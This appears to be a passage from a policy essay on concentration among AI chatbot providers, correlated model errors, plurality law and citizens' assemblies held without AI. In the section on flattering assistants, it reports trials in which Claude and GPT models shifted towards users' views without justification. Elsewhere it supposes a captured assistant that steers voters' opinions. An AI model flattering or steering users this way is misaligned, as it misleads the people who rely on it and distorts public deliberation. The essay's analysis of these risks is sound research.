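The index's actual value depends on what one counts. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* reports estimates for May 2026 from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. ChatGPT had 46.4 percent of the market, down from 65.3 percent in December 2024. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent, Anthropic's Claude had 10.3 percent, and five others shared most of the rest. These shares give an index of about 3,060.

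Web traffic is more concentrated. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* puts ChatGPT's share at 61.7 percent and Gemini's at 24.4 percent in February 2026, for a concentration index of about 4,440. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate for September 2026 that would put the index above 6,500, though the estimate is second-hand and covers only six chatbots. Still, sessions are probably a better guide to influence than headcounts, because they give more weight to people who consult an assistant all day.

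Users can also reduce their dependence on one company by comparing several. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *New Data* that the share of chatbot users with more than one app rose from 5 percent in late 2023 to 20 percent two years later.

### How similar are different companies' models?

The index treats each company as a separate source. If five equal providers make errors that correlate at 0.8, the formula for the effective number of independent opinions gives 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 1.2. The formula can be extended to unequal shares. Let H be the index divided by 10,000, let ρ be the correlation, and suppose that a society's opinion is an average of the providers' answers, weighted by their shares. The effective number is then

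1 / (H + (1 − H)ρ)

| Correlation between providers' errors | Shares of 60, 20, 10 and 10% | Five equal providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Breaking up the leading provider would make the society's opinion much more reliable if the models' errors were independent, but would hardly help if those errors had a correlation of 0.8.

Dividing users among several providers would still protect against deliberate manipulation. An owner or government that takes control of one provider can steer only that provider's users. In the earlier example, an assistant that moved everybody's opinion by 2 points turned a tied vote into 53.2 percent in favour. If 60 percent of voters used that assistant, the result would be about 51.9 percent in favour, and if 20 percent did, it would be about 50.6 percent.

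The best-known evidence that AI models resemble one another concerns the wording and ideas in their answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They compared the answers using software that converts texts into lists of numbers. By this measure, answers from different models were on average 71 to 82 percent similar. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

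These percentages overstate how alike the ideas are, and they are not error correlations. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that when two answers to the same request expressed different ideas, they still scored above 0.8, the threshold Jiang and colleagues used, in 20 to 32 percent of cases. Pairs in the original study passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. But people might well choose the river too, and nobody had collected human answers for comparison.

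In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer. This happened 60 percent of the time on one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when different companies had made them.

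The team also simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had ranked them independently, the figure would have been about 0.3 percent.

Models may share errors simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) found that much of the apparent excess agreement between models disappeared after adjusting for difficulty, and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected. But this adjustment can also hide similarity. When the analysis included only OpenAI's models, they looked independent because any question they all got wrong was treated as hard. Their similarity became visible only when the analysis included other companies' models.

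When five assistants give someone the same wrong answer, the reason makes little difference to that person, but it matters for choosing a remedy. If shared training causes the agreement, providers could train their models differently, but that may not help if the questions are just hard.

The measurement closest to 0.8 comes from forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average, which makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro cites a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

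Part of the 0.77 correlation may reflect events that nobody could have predicted. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. By this definition, two forecasters who always said 50 percent would have perfectly correlated errors, though neither would be biased. Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to the forecasting website where the questions came from. He found none, but his test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

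*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) found a lower correlation of 0.40 between small open models from four developers on questions about common misconceptions. It also identified one cause of similarity, a common training step in which a model learns from pairs of answers to give the kind people prefer. In one family of models, this step raised the correlation between copies of the same model from 0.56 to 0.80.

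In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models by compressing pairs of their answers together, since texts with common patterns take less space together than separately. After a correction for which characters the models used, the pairs that differed most by this measure had about half as many excess shared errors as the most similar pairs. Similarity in meaning made almost no difference. The compression measure is only a modest predictor, but outsiders could calculate it without a company's help.

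For factual questions, a correlation between 0.4 and 0.8 in providers' errors seems plausible, which would make five equal providers equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.9 independent sources. Moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can compare models' values but can't measure their errors.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models, half American and half Chinese, a choice of actions in 3,000 everyday dilemmas. Each action expressed a value such as security or kindness. The researchers counted how often each model chose each value, and these profiles correlated at 0.99 or more for every pair of models. Profiles of 47 Americans correlated from −0.79 to 0.98.

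That contrast is partly a result of the design. Each person answered about a hundred questions, while most of the models answered 15,000, so chance affected the human profiles far more. Averages over thousands of dilemmas can also hide disagreement about particular ones. The models' average profile correlated at 0.99 with the human average. The models may resemble the average person much more than most people do, and if so, someone who follows their advice would move towards that average.

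Other studies find differences between companies. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), models judged 116 short moral scenarios. Most gave more weight to care and fairness than Americans did, but the balance among values varied by company. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) reports that models from the same company generally had similar priorities when values conflicted. Because it used scenarios on which models disagreed strongly, it can't show how often they disagree in ordinary use. A user who switches companies may get a somewhat different moral outlook, but the range of outlooks is probably narrower than among people.

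### Competition and plurality law

Competition law in the EU, the UK and the US allows a company to become dominant by making a better product, even if it ends up with 60 percent of a market. But the company may not use its dominance to shut out rivals, and authorities can stop it from buying them.

An American court has already restricted how one company can distribute its AI assistant. In 2024 a federal judge found that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying other companies to make its search engine the default. In September 2025 he barred Google from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini app and ordered it to share some search data with competitors. Google has appealed.

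In December 2025 Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend terms that kept other companies' AI chatbots off WhatsApp, and the European Commission opened its own investigation. The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. The list of services it covers includes virtual assistants but has no separate entry for chatbots.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority can set rules for companies it designates as having "strategic market status". It gave Google that status in search in October 2025. The decision covers the AI summaries in Google's search results but not the Gemini assistant. Earlier that year, the authority concluded that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger because Microsoft did not control OpenAI.

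These measures are useful because they stop a company from using its control of phones or messaging to control the advice people get. But regulators designed them to protect competition, and competing providers can still all give the same answer.

Media plurality law deals more directly with influence over opinion. A merger can leave consumers with plenty of choice and still give one owner too much say in what counts as news. In 2017, for example, the European Commission cleared 21st Century Fox's bid for full ownership of the broadcaster Sky on competition grounds. Britain's competition authority then examined the deal's effect on media plurality and found that the deal would give the Murdoch family too much influence over the news. Ministers accepted a plan to sell Sky News.

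British ministers can order such a review only when a merger involves media companies, but OpenAI grew mainly by attracting users. German broadcasting law also covers companies that grow without merging. Since the 1990s it has presumed that a company has dominant power over opinion if its channels reach 30 percent of the television audience. In 2006 the commission that applies this rule blocked the publisher Axel Springer from buying a television group, counting the publisher's newspapers as additional influence. Courts later held the decision unlawful. Comparing a chatbot's influence with a newspaper's would be at least as hard as comparing a newspaper's with a television channel's.

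The European Media Freedom Act, most of which took effect in August 2025, requires member states to assess media mergers for their effect on pluralism. The United States limits ownership of broadcast stations, which use scarce frequencies, but has no general plurality test for newspapers or websites. No authority in the EU, the UK or the US appears to have applied a plurality test to an AI assistant.

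Ofcom, the British media regulator, has developed methods of measuring influence that could help. It has asked people where they get their news and calculated each owner's share of all the sources named. It also distinguishes the company that presents news from the one that produces it, because one newsroom may supply several channels. Measuring AI providers' influence requires the same distinction, because market-share figures list Microsoft's Copilot as a separate assistant even though it has relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

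### Easier switching and public models

People are freer to leave a provider if they can take their history with them. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them a right to move personal data they have provided from one service to another, and Britain kept that right after leaving the EU. The US has no general federal equivalent, though California and some other states have similar rules. People can download their ChatGPT conversations. But under official EU guidance, the GDPR right doesn't cover what a company has inferred about a user, which may be much of what makes an assistant seem to know someone.

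Interoperability rules would let rival assistants work with the same phones and apps. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must give competitors access to the Android features that Gemini uses. Britain's regulator could impose similar requirements on Apple and Google, whose mobile platforms have strategic market status. American law has no such general requirement, although courts can order access as a remedy.

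Portability has an awkward side effect. A file that describes someone's opinions lets a new assistant agree with them from the first day.

Public models and open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, could also weaken a dominant provider's influence. The developer of an open-weight model can't take back copies that others have downloaded. The EU's AI Act exempts many open-source models from some documentation duties, and the EU has funded OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that builds models for European languages. In the US, the government's 2025 AI Action Plan encouraged open-weight models, and the National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed about $150 million to open models for research. Britain has paid for public supercomputers, but its planned assistant for government websites uses Anthropic's technology, so it wouldn't add an independent source.

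Open models have had little effect on the market for assistants so far. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that releases its models' parameters, had 3.2 percent of that market, according to Sensor Tower. Open models may also spread errors. Kim and colleagues found that models with the same underlying architecture agreed more often when wrong, so a hundred services built on one open model might add little independence. Those services would still help against capture, because nobody could change all of them with one instruction.

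### Opening models to inspection

Auditors could ask every major model the same contested questions, publish the answers after each update, and report how often different companies' models made the same factual mistakes. People could then see when a provider's position had shifted, even if they disagreed about whether the shift was good.

The EU has come closest to requiring disclosure. Under the AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data. In the accompanying voluntary code of practice, companies with the most capable models agree to tell the EU's AI Office which principles a model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse to discuss. The code is meant to manage severe risks rather than to inform voters.

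Britain has no comparable duty. In the US, California's law on advanced AI requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, but not to disclose how their models treat contested values. The federal government has used its purchasing power instead. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that were truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and in December the White House budget office set out the information that agencies should require from sellers.

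Whoever writes the questions for an audit also influences the result. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes a project to make AI-generated images of public spaces reflect a community's values. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants compared images in pairs, and the developers trained the model on the majority's choices. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's, but a neutral vote could mean either that someone saw no difference or that they rejected the comparison. Mushkani argues that the people affected should have a say in the categories and later revisions, as well as the results.

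### What providers promise

Some companies already publish the principles they train their models to follow. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which the company rewrote in January 2026, asks the model to be even-handed on political questions and to respect people's ability to reason for themselves. It warns that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, tells the company's models not to pursue an agenda of their own and to present several perspectives on contested questions.

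Publishing these documents lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with the company's stated intention. But they are still promises that the company writes, interprets and can change. If all the leading companies adopted the same idea of balance, their models might also become more alike.

Researchers have proposed pluralistic alignment, which means training an AI system to represent several value systems. The system might present the full range of reasonable views, adopt whichever view a user chooses, or give different answers in the same proportions as a population would.

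Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, designed a system that would also change as a society's values do. It first uses many people's choices between pairs of answers to find a few basic dimensions on which answers differ. It then represents each person's values as weights on those dimensions. Suppose answer A scores 3 on the first dimension and 1 on the second, while answer B scores 1 and 4. A person with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives A a total of 2.6 and B a total of 1.6, so they prefer A. A person with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives A 1.6 and B 3.1, so they prefer B.

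When a user asks a question, the system drafts several answers, and a "jury" of simulated people votes on which one to give. Developers would need only a new set of weights to add a juror. Freedman tested the idea with invented jurors from the sixteenth, twentieth and twenty-first centuries, and found that the choice of jurors and voting rule could change the outcome substantially.

The dimensions stay fixed, so if people came to care about something outside them, such as the welfare of AI systems, no set of weights could represent it. New jurors might also have formed their opinions by talking to the system. Updating the jury would then feed the system's own influence back into the system, as in Qiu and colleagues' model.

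### Many viewpoints from one company

If one company offered a hundred viewpoints, other companies might seem unnecessary, and Begin and colleagues have some evidence for this. When they gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation between their errors fell from 0.60 to 0.44. Mixing models from two developers brought it to 0.40, which is only slightly lower. If this holds for larger models, one provider could supply nearly as much variety as two.

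The more important difference is that a single provider can take all the variety away. A printer in 1788 who published both the abolitionists and the planters was good for public debate, but he could stop printing either side whenever he liked, or whenever a minister threatened him. If there were several printers, the abolitionists could go to another. Similarly, one AI provider's hundred viewpoints all depend on the same managers, security and government orders.

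The provider also decides how to present each viewpoint. An assistant might describe a religious argument against euthanasia in terms no believer would recognise, and users who relied on it for every side of the question would have no reason to notice. Independent providers can expose one another's distortions, unless their models share them.

Pluralistic training is therefore a useful addition to having several providers, especially while their models are so similar, but it can't replace them.

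### Who decides what counts as balance?

A regulator that can decide an AI system presents too narrow a range of views can also decide which views are missing. China's rules for generative AI require it to uphold "core socialist values". The American order on neutral models names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Supporters see the order as correcting bias, but a later president could use the same power against the opposite views.

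Ownership rules carry less of this risk because they don't require officials to judge what anybody says. But officials can still use their power over a merger to bargain over content. In July 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission approved Skydance's takeover of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised viewpoint diversity in its programming and an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS News.

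American constitutional law restricts how a government could limit an AI provider's influence. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that freedom of the press did not protect a news agency from competition law, but in 1974 it struck down a Florida law that forced newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it reasoned that a government may not change a private company's mix of speech just to achieve a better balance.

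Courts have not settled whether an AI model's answers count as protected speech. If the answers are protected, the government should still be able to break up a provider for abusing its market power, but it probably could not order the provider to give conservatives and progressives equal space. There are also limits on what the government can make companies disclose. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech.

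European law gives governments more room to limit a provider's influence. The European Court of Human Rights, whose rulings bind Britain as well as the EU's members, has held that states have a duty to guarantee pluralism in broadcasting. A government could invoke that duty to protect minority views, or to justify controlling a provider it disliked. Any plurality rule for AI would therefore need an independent regulator and a right of appeal to the courts.

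### Assistants that flatter

Limiting the largest provider could also make people's sources worse. If a dozen companies compete for users, some may find it profitable to build an assistant for each political camp. The concentration index and the correlation between models would both fall, but each person would hear mostly what they already believed. The formula for independent sources doesn't account for this because it applies only when somebody combines the answers, and only a fifth of users had two or more apps.

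Keeping one large provider does not protect against fragmentation, because people who want agreement can already get it from a single company. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that an assistant that agrees with each user looks pluralistic overall, because its answers reproduce the whole range of users' opinions, yet exposes none of them to disagreement.

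Vishwarupe and colleagues propose testing whether an assistant changes its position because a user has given a new reason or has merely insisted. In small trials, a Claude model and a GPT model often moved towards the user's view on contested questions without justifying the change well. A public body could run such a test on widely used products and publish the results, without ordering any company to say anything. It would need criteria for what counts as a good reason to change position, but it wouldn't have to decide whether the original position was correct. People with different values will disagree about those criteria too, so it would be better if several bodies ran the test and published theirs.

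## Where should people deliberate without AI?

Someone who doubts one company's assistant can ask another's, but the second may make the same mistake. People who reason together without any assistant might notice it. A society could want such groups to keep some judgements independent, to keep people practised at reasoning, or to make decisions legitimate in the eyes of those they bind, and these purposes call for different rules.

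Independence requires the strictest restrictions on AI use. If a group forms its view without consulting the AI that everyone else consults, its agreement with them is real support for their view, and its disagreement is a warning. A society needs only some groups like this, but their members have to avoid the AI until they have made up their minds, even at home.

Keeping up the skill of reasoning requires much less isolation from AI, but nearly everyone would have to practise reasoning without it regularly, in schools, clubs and workplaces rather than at a rare national event. They could use AI for the rest of the week, much as someone who drives to work can stay fit by running.

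Whether using AI makes a decision less legitimate depends on whether the people affected would object to how it was used. A defendant might reject a verdict from jurors who had asked a chatbot whether he was guilty, but not mind if software had transcribed the trial.

### Juries, cardinals and exam candidates

American judges already forbid jurors to use outside sources. The Western District of Washington's *Preliminary Jury Instructions* (2021) bar any research, even looking up a word in a dictionary, and require jurors to report anyone who approaches them about the case. The Ninth Circuit's *Conduct of the Jury*, a model instruction for federal courts in the western states, also forbids jurors to discuss the case among themselves until the judge sends them to deliberate. They therefore hear all the evidence before each other's opinions, which makes it less likely that everyone will follow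 whoever speaks first.

These rules presumably cover chatbots too. An article in the National Law Review points out that a chatbot may invent a legal rule, and that no lawyer can cross-examine it. Even if a chatbot were always right, defendants would be unable to answer what it had told the jury.

Judges have trouble enforcing the ban. According to the National Law Review, a court must establish that a juror broke the rules and that this influenced the verdict, and with AI it is hard to find out even which chatbot the juror used. In November 2026, a judge in Los Angeles County ended a month-long murder trial over a juror's use of social media. Another juror said in *Juror's social media use prompts mistrial in murder case* (The Signal, 2026) that some of the group had turned to their phones because they no longer wanted to take part in the discussion. *Lindsay Clancy's attorney asks judge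 to investigate the lone juror* (Casey, 2026) reports that after a Massachusetts jury failed to agree in a murder case, a defence lawyer asked for a record of one juror's calls and texts. Nobody has proved that this juror used a phone, and a list of calls and texts would not reveal a conversation with a chatbot.

The Catholic Church isolates cardinals far more thoroughly when they elect a pope. The cardinals swear an oath of secrecy, live inside the Vatican, and give up phones, newspapers and television until somebody wins two-thirds of the votes. Technicians search the Sistine Chapel for hidden devices, and in May 2025 the Vatican also switched off its mobile phone signal. The 133 cardinals elected Leo XIV on the second day. But before the conclave they had spent about two weeks discussing the Church's future in daily meetings, and they could use their phones each evening. The conclave protects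 the vote from outside pressure, but it does much less to keep the cardinals' opinions independent. It is also easier to spend two days isolating 133 men who all believe in the rules than to isolate the public.

Exam candidates may study with any source, including AI, but must then show what they can do without it. Exams work best in a supervised room. In December 2025 the Association of Chartered Certified Accountants, a global professional body, announced that it would largely stop letting candidates sit its exams at home because cheating had become too hard to prevent. Exams are a good model for keeping up a skill, but they do little for independent thinking, because students who all revised with the same assistant may well repeat its answers.

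### Assemblies chosen by lot

DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide* describes a citizens' assembly as a group of people, chosen by lottery to reflect their community, who learn about an issue, discuss it with the help of facilitators, and make recommendations. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney et al., 2026) reports that governments and other organisations have held more than 1,000 assemblies and similar events.

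The German-speaking region of Belgium, which has about 80,000 people, made its assemblies permanent by law in 2019, more than three years before ChatGPT was released. A council of 24 residents serving 18-month terms chooses the subjects, and separate assemblies of up to 50 people deliberate on them. The regional parliament has to discuss the recommendations and give reasons if it rejects any.

Some assemblies still use hardly any technology. In April 2026, a reporter for the Italian magazine Internazionale watched one in Brussels work on the city's rubbish problem. The organisers had invited 10,000 residents, heard back from 760, and picked 45 of them to work with 15 members of the regional parliament over five meetings. People wrote ideas on sticky notes, a facilitator copied them onto a flip chart, and almost nobody looked at a phone, seemingly without needing a rule against it.

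Courts and parliaments made rules about AI in 2025 and 2026, but seldom to protect independent judgement. Many court rules are about documents, such as the Illinois 19th Judicial Circuit Court's *Standing Order Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Litigation* (2025), which covers lawyers and people who represent themselves. New York's courts went further and limited judges and staff to approved AI tools, and the Advisory Committee on Artificial Intelligence and the Courts (2026) published ethical recommendations for them. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales advises against using AI for legal analysis. In September 2025, leaders of the US House of Representatives announced that members and staff would get Microsoft's Copilot assistant. The European Parliament switched off built-in AI features on its members' work devices in early 2026 to protect data.

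Assembly organisers have mostly been adding AI, for transcription, translation and summaries. Weinberg (2026) argues in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such uses well.

### A weekend in Dallas

The best-known test of what people can do without AI is America in One Room, held in September 2019, before chatbots were common. Researchers brought 526 registered American voters to a hotel in Dallas for a long weekend, and 523 stayed to the end. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compares the participants with 844 people who answered the same questions but did not attend.

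Participants met in randomly assigned groups of about 13, each with a moderator trained to hide their own views. The groups discussed 47 policy proposals, using briefings that experts from opposing sides had checked, and then questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. Before and after the weekend, participants rated each proposal from 0 to 10 on a confidential form instead of voting by a show of hands.

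Democrats and Republicans had been deeply divided over 26 of the proposals. They moved significantly closer on 20 of these, relative to the comparison group. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants go home before they could apply to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 percent. Democratic support for giving every newborn child a government savings bond fell from 62 to 21 percent. Each party's supporters also rated the other party 13 or 14 points more warmly on a 100-point scale. (Persuasion's *Deliberation Can Save Democracy* gives the number of proposals as all 26, but that is true only of people who started at one end of the scale.)

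Just reading the briefings would probably not have had this effect. Fishkin and colleagues report that in similar earlier events, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* that most of the change in participants' views after a weekend of deliberation faded. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative), their average view on immigration moved from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend, but had risen to 4.01 ten months later. Across all subjects, any lasting change was too small to distinguish from change in the comparison group. The participants did, however, vote differently from that group in the 2020 election, which Fishkin and colleagues attribute to greater political engagement. An assembly should therefore record its conclusions before people go home,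 and a single weekend is unlikely to keep anyone practised at deliberating.

The experiment shows that ordinary people can reconsider strong opinions without AI. It can't show that leaving AI out helped, because no group used AI. Agreement also doesn't prove that people moved towards the right answer, because all 40 or so groups used the same briefings, and a mistake in those could have misled every group.

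### Technology in the room

Two recent British trials offer some evidence of how technology changes deliberation. In Camden, a London borough, 41 residents discussed adult social care in three online sessions. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop*, written by one of the organisers, describes how participants began on video and then moved to audio-only rooms. Several said they would have preferred to keep the video, and the organiser concluded that seeing each other was essential for building relationships.

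A trained facilitator led part of the discussion. Participants ran the rest themselves, with software that nudged anyone who had not spoken. Some groups sat in silence at first but improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 percent of participants felt they had been able to contribute, though some quieter people still said almost nothing. Several participants found 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long. These are an organiser's impressions rather than a controlled comparison, but they suggest that replacing the facilitator can make discussion worse even when, as here, all the arguments come from people.

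The other trial compared groups with and without an AI adviser. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes two three-hour meetings in Ravensthorpe, a suburb in the north of England. Fourteen residents worked without AI. A week later, fifteen others could ask questions of a chatbot that drew on local climate documents. Council officers and a researcher scored the proposals without knowing which group had made them. The AI group's proposals scored about 37 percent higher on average.

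Both groups had some excellent ideas, and the AI group's advantage came partly from having fewer poor ones. The AI group also produced fewer proposals, 18 compared with the other group's 24, because consulting the chatbot took time. The statistical tests assume the proposals are independent, but all 42 came from only six tables, so one or two lively tables could have produced much of the difference. Residents were also not randomly assigned to the groups.

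Some people in the AI group rated their knowledge of climate change lower after the meeting than before it. Spaiser and colleagues worry that such people may come to trust their own experience less. In one published exchange, the chatbot correctly called Ravensthorpe a suburb and then described it as a rural area. None of the residents corrected the mistake in the extract, and they went on to talk about crops.

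For a practical question such as where to put bicycle lanes, the benefits of an AI adviser may well outweigh these drawbacks. But higher scores don't help if the purpose is to find out what residents think independently of AI.

### Skills that people stop using

Chwalisz and colleagues compare the skills of deliberation to muscles, which weaken without exercise. They list seven, including reasoning, listening to others and examining one's own values. To judge whether a tool strengthens or replaces a skill, they borrow a test from the scientist David Krakauer, which looks at what a person can still do when the tool is taken away. People who have trained with an abacus, for example, can do arithmetic without one.

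A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared doctors' colonoscopies without AI before and after the clinics introduced a system that highlights possible growths. Doctors still did some examinations without the system after it arrived. In examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

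The other well-known study provides weaker evidence. Researchers led by Nataliya Kosmyna at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded brain activity in 54 people who wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine, or with neither. The ChatGPT users showed weaker connections between brain regions, and many could not quote what they had just written. But only 18 people took part in the session where some of the ChatGPT users had to write without it, and less brain activity may simply mean the task is easier. Chwalisz and colleagues cite this work and consider a loss of skill plausible, but they say the evidence is not yet fully established.

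We can't infer much about moral reasoning from either study. Doctors look for growths many times a week, and a laboratory can check whether they were right. People reason about right and wrong in arguments with their families, at work, and while watching films, so an assistant would have to replace a great deal of this reasoning before they fell out of practice. But a decline could go unnoticed for a long time, because nobody keeps statistics on moral judgement like those that eventually show when a doctor is missing more growths.

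Adults may also keep skills that children who grow up with AI assistants never acquire. Schools could test these skills, much as they test arithmetic. Without AI, pupils would state an argument they disagree with in terms its supporters accept, find an inconsistency in their own position, and explain what would change their mind. Comparing results over the years would give better evidence of whether these skills are declining than brain scans of essay writers.

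### One assembly, step by step

Suppose a region holds an assembly of 50 residents over three weekends to decide whether to ban octopus farming. The organisers want the answer to be as independent of AI as reasonably possible.

The organizers would use ordinary software to draw names by lot, since this requires no judgment about octopuses. They would balance the group by age and education, as usual, and also by how often people use AI. They would reveal the subject only when the first meeting began, so nobody could look it up beforehand. Each member would then write down a first opinion, the reasons for it, and where those reasons came from.

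The briefing papers need the most care because everybody reads them. A fishing company, an animal welfare group and two biologists who disagree about octopus pain could each write their own part without AI, and each could correct the others' descriptions of its case. The organisers could not control whether a biologist had used AI in earlier research, but they could require every factual claim to cite a document that a person had read, and they could publish the authors' names.

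Members would leave their phones, watches and smart glasses in lockers and talk in groups of ten with a human facilitator. The five groups would not talk to each other until each had written down its conclusions, so that a persuasive speaker in one could not sway all of them. If a member asked how long an octopus lives, a librarian would find the answer and show its source. This would be slower than asking a chatbot, which is a real drawback for people who have given up their weekends.

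The organisers could house members in a hotel overnight, as in Dallas, but members would still have phones in their rooms and would go home between weekends. The organisers would ask them not to discuss octopus farming with an AI system and to bring any questions to the librarian instead. Members would rate the proposal confidentially each evening and again the next morning. If many ratings moved the same way overnight, the organisers would know that something outside the room had influenced people, though it might have been a television programme rather than an AI system.

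Nobody could check compliance fully. Software that claims to detect AI-written text makes too many mistakes to justify accusing anyone. Each morning the organisers could ask members what they had read or consulted, and promise not to punish an honest answer. Someone who admitted asking a chatbot could share its answer with the group, and the others could then dispute it. An assembly can be this lenient. The prosecutor in the Los Angeles County murder trial said it had run out of jurors, but an assembly of 50 can lose three members and still finish.

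At the end, the members would write the recommendations themselves and vote in secret. AI could then translate the text for publication, as long as a person checked the translation. The organisers would also publish the members' first opinions anonymously, so that outsiders could see what had changed.

### People who arrive already influenced

The strongest objection is that locking up the phones comes too late. The members may have used AI assistants for years, and will bring the assistants' arguments with them even if they have forgotten the source. Few participants in the writing experiments noticed that their assistant was biased.

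The objection is largely right about independence. If the errors in the 50 members' opinions had a correlation of 0.2 when the members arrived, those opinions would count as fewer than five independent ones. An assembly could recover some independence by asking where each claim came from. If thirty members believe that octopuses feel no pain because they all got the claim from the same assistant, the group can treat it as one report instead of thirty. If this halved the correlation, the 50 opinions would count as more than eight independent ones. This useful gain depends on people remembering their sources, and members also pick up new shared errors from discussion.

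Waiting also helps a little. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation with an AI wears off within months, but people who consult an assistant every day would have to stop for a long time. Recruiting people who seldom use one is easier, and for now an organiser could probably find enough of them. If that changes, an assembly will have to draw its members from communities that have kept AI out of daily life, and they will be less like the rest of the population.

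The objection is weaker against the other two purposes. People practise reasoning when they answer a neighbour who disagrees, wherever their arguments came from. People bound by a decision may also reasonably want those who made it to be able to explain and defend it themselves. Jurors have always arrived with opinions from newspapers and parents, yet courts still exclude outside sources during the trial.

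### People who need assistive tools

A rule against all AI would exclude some people. Deaf people may rely on automatic captions, blind people on software that describes images, and people who speak another language on machine translation. Chwalisz and colleagues see little downside to captioning, transcription and translation, because they save time without doing any of the deliberating. They are much warier of AI that drafts what a participant says.

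Some people need help putting their reasons into words. Someone who has had a stroke may use a device that turns a few words into a full sentence, and the device may add a reason the speaker did not have in mind. A human assistant could do the same, and courts have already faced this problem. Since 2022, deaf jurors in England and Wales have been able to bring a sign-language interpreter into the jury room, and an interpreter who tries to influence the jury commits an offence.

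An assembly could follow that example by basing its rule on what a tool does. Members could use tools that convey their own or other people's words, but not tools that supply facts, reasons or opinions. The rule should apply to everyone, so that nobody has to disclose a disability to get permission. If a member needs help composing sentences, the organisers should pay for a trained human assistant, or let the member use their own device and give them time to correct its output.

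Organisers also need to consider people with little education. Most of the Ravensthorpe participants were women of Pakistani background, many on low incomes, and most of those who had the chatbot said it gave them interesting ideas and helped them understand what could work locally. Lawyers and professors can manage more easily without one. An assembly that excludes chatbots should provide librarians and experts whom everyone can question, or the members who already know the most will have an even greater advantage.

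## Would safeguards block AI-assisted moral progress?

An assembly that excludes chatbots loses whatever its members could have learned from them. The same objection applies, to some degree, to every safeguard that slows or limits AI's influence on a society's values.

The British campaign against the slave trade relied on better information, wider sympathy and sharper criticism. Thomas Clarkson interviewed sailors about conditions on the ships. Olaudah Equiano, a former slave, published his life story in 1789, and thousands of people read it. Pamphleteers asked how a Christian country could buy and sell human beings. AI systems could now offer all three kinds of help to a billion people, at any hour and in most languages. Rules that restrict these systems would therefore prolong wrongs, harming people who seldom have a say in the rules.

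Blocking AI-assisted moral progress could do a lot of harm. Suppose a practice harms 50,000 people a year, and a society would give it up after ten years of debate with AI's help or thirty years without it. Excluding AI would then harm a million more people. Slow deliberation already does harm today. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes how American patients, doctors and officials debated and eventually agreed on a fairer formula for allocating donated kidneys. According to the essay, this took 20 years, and patients were waiting for kidneys throughout.

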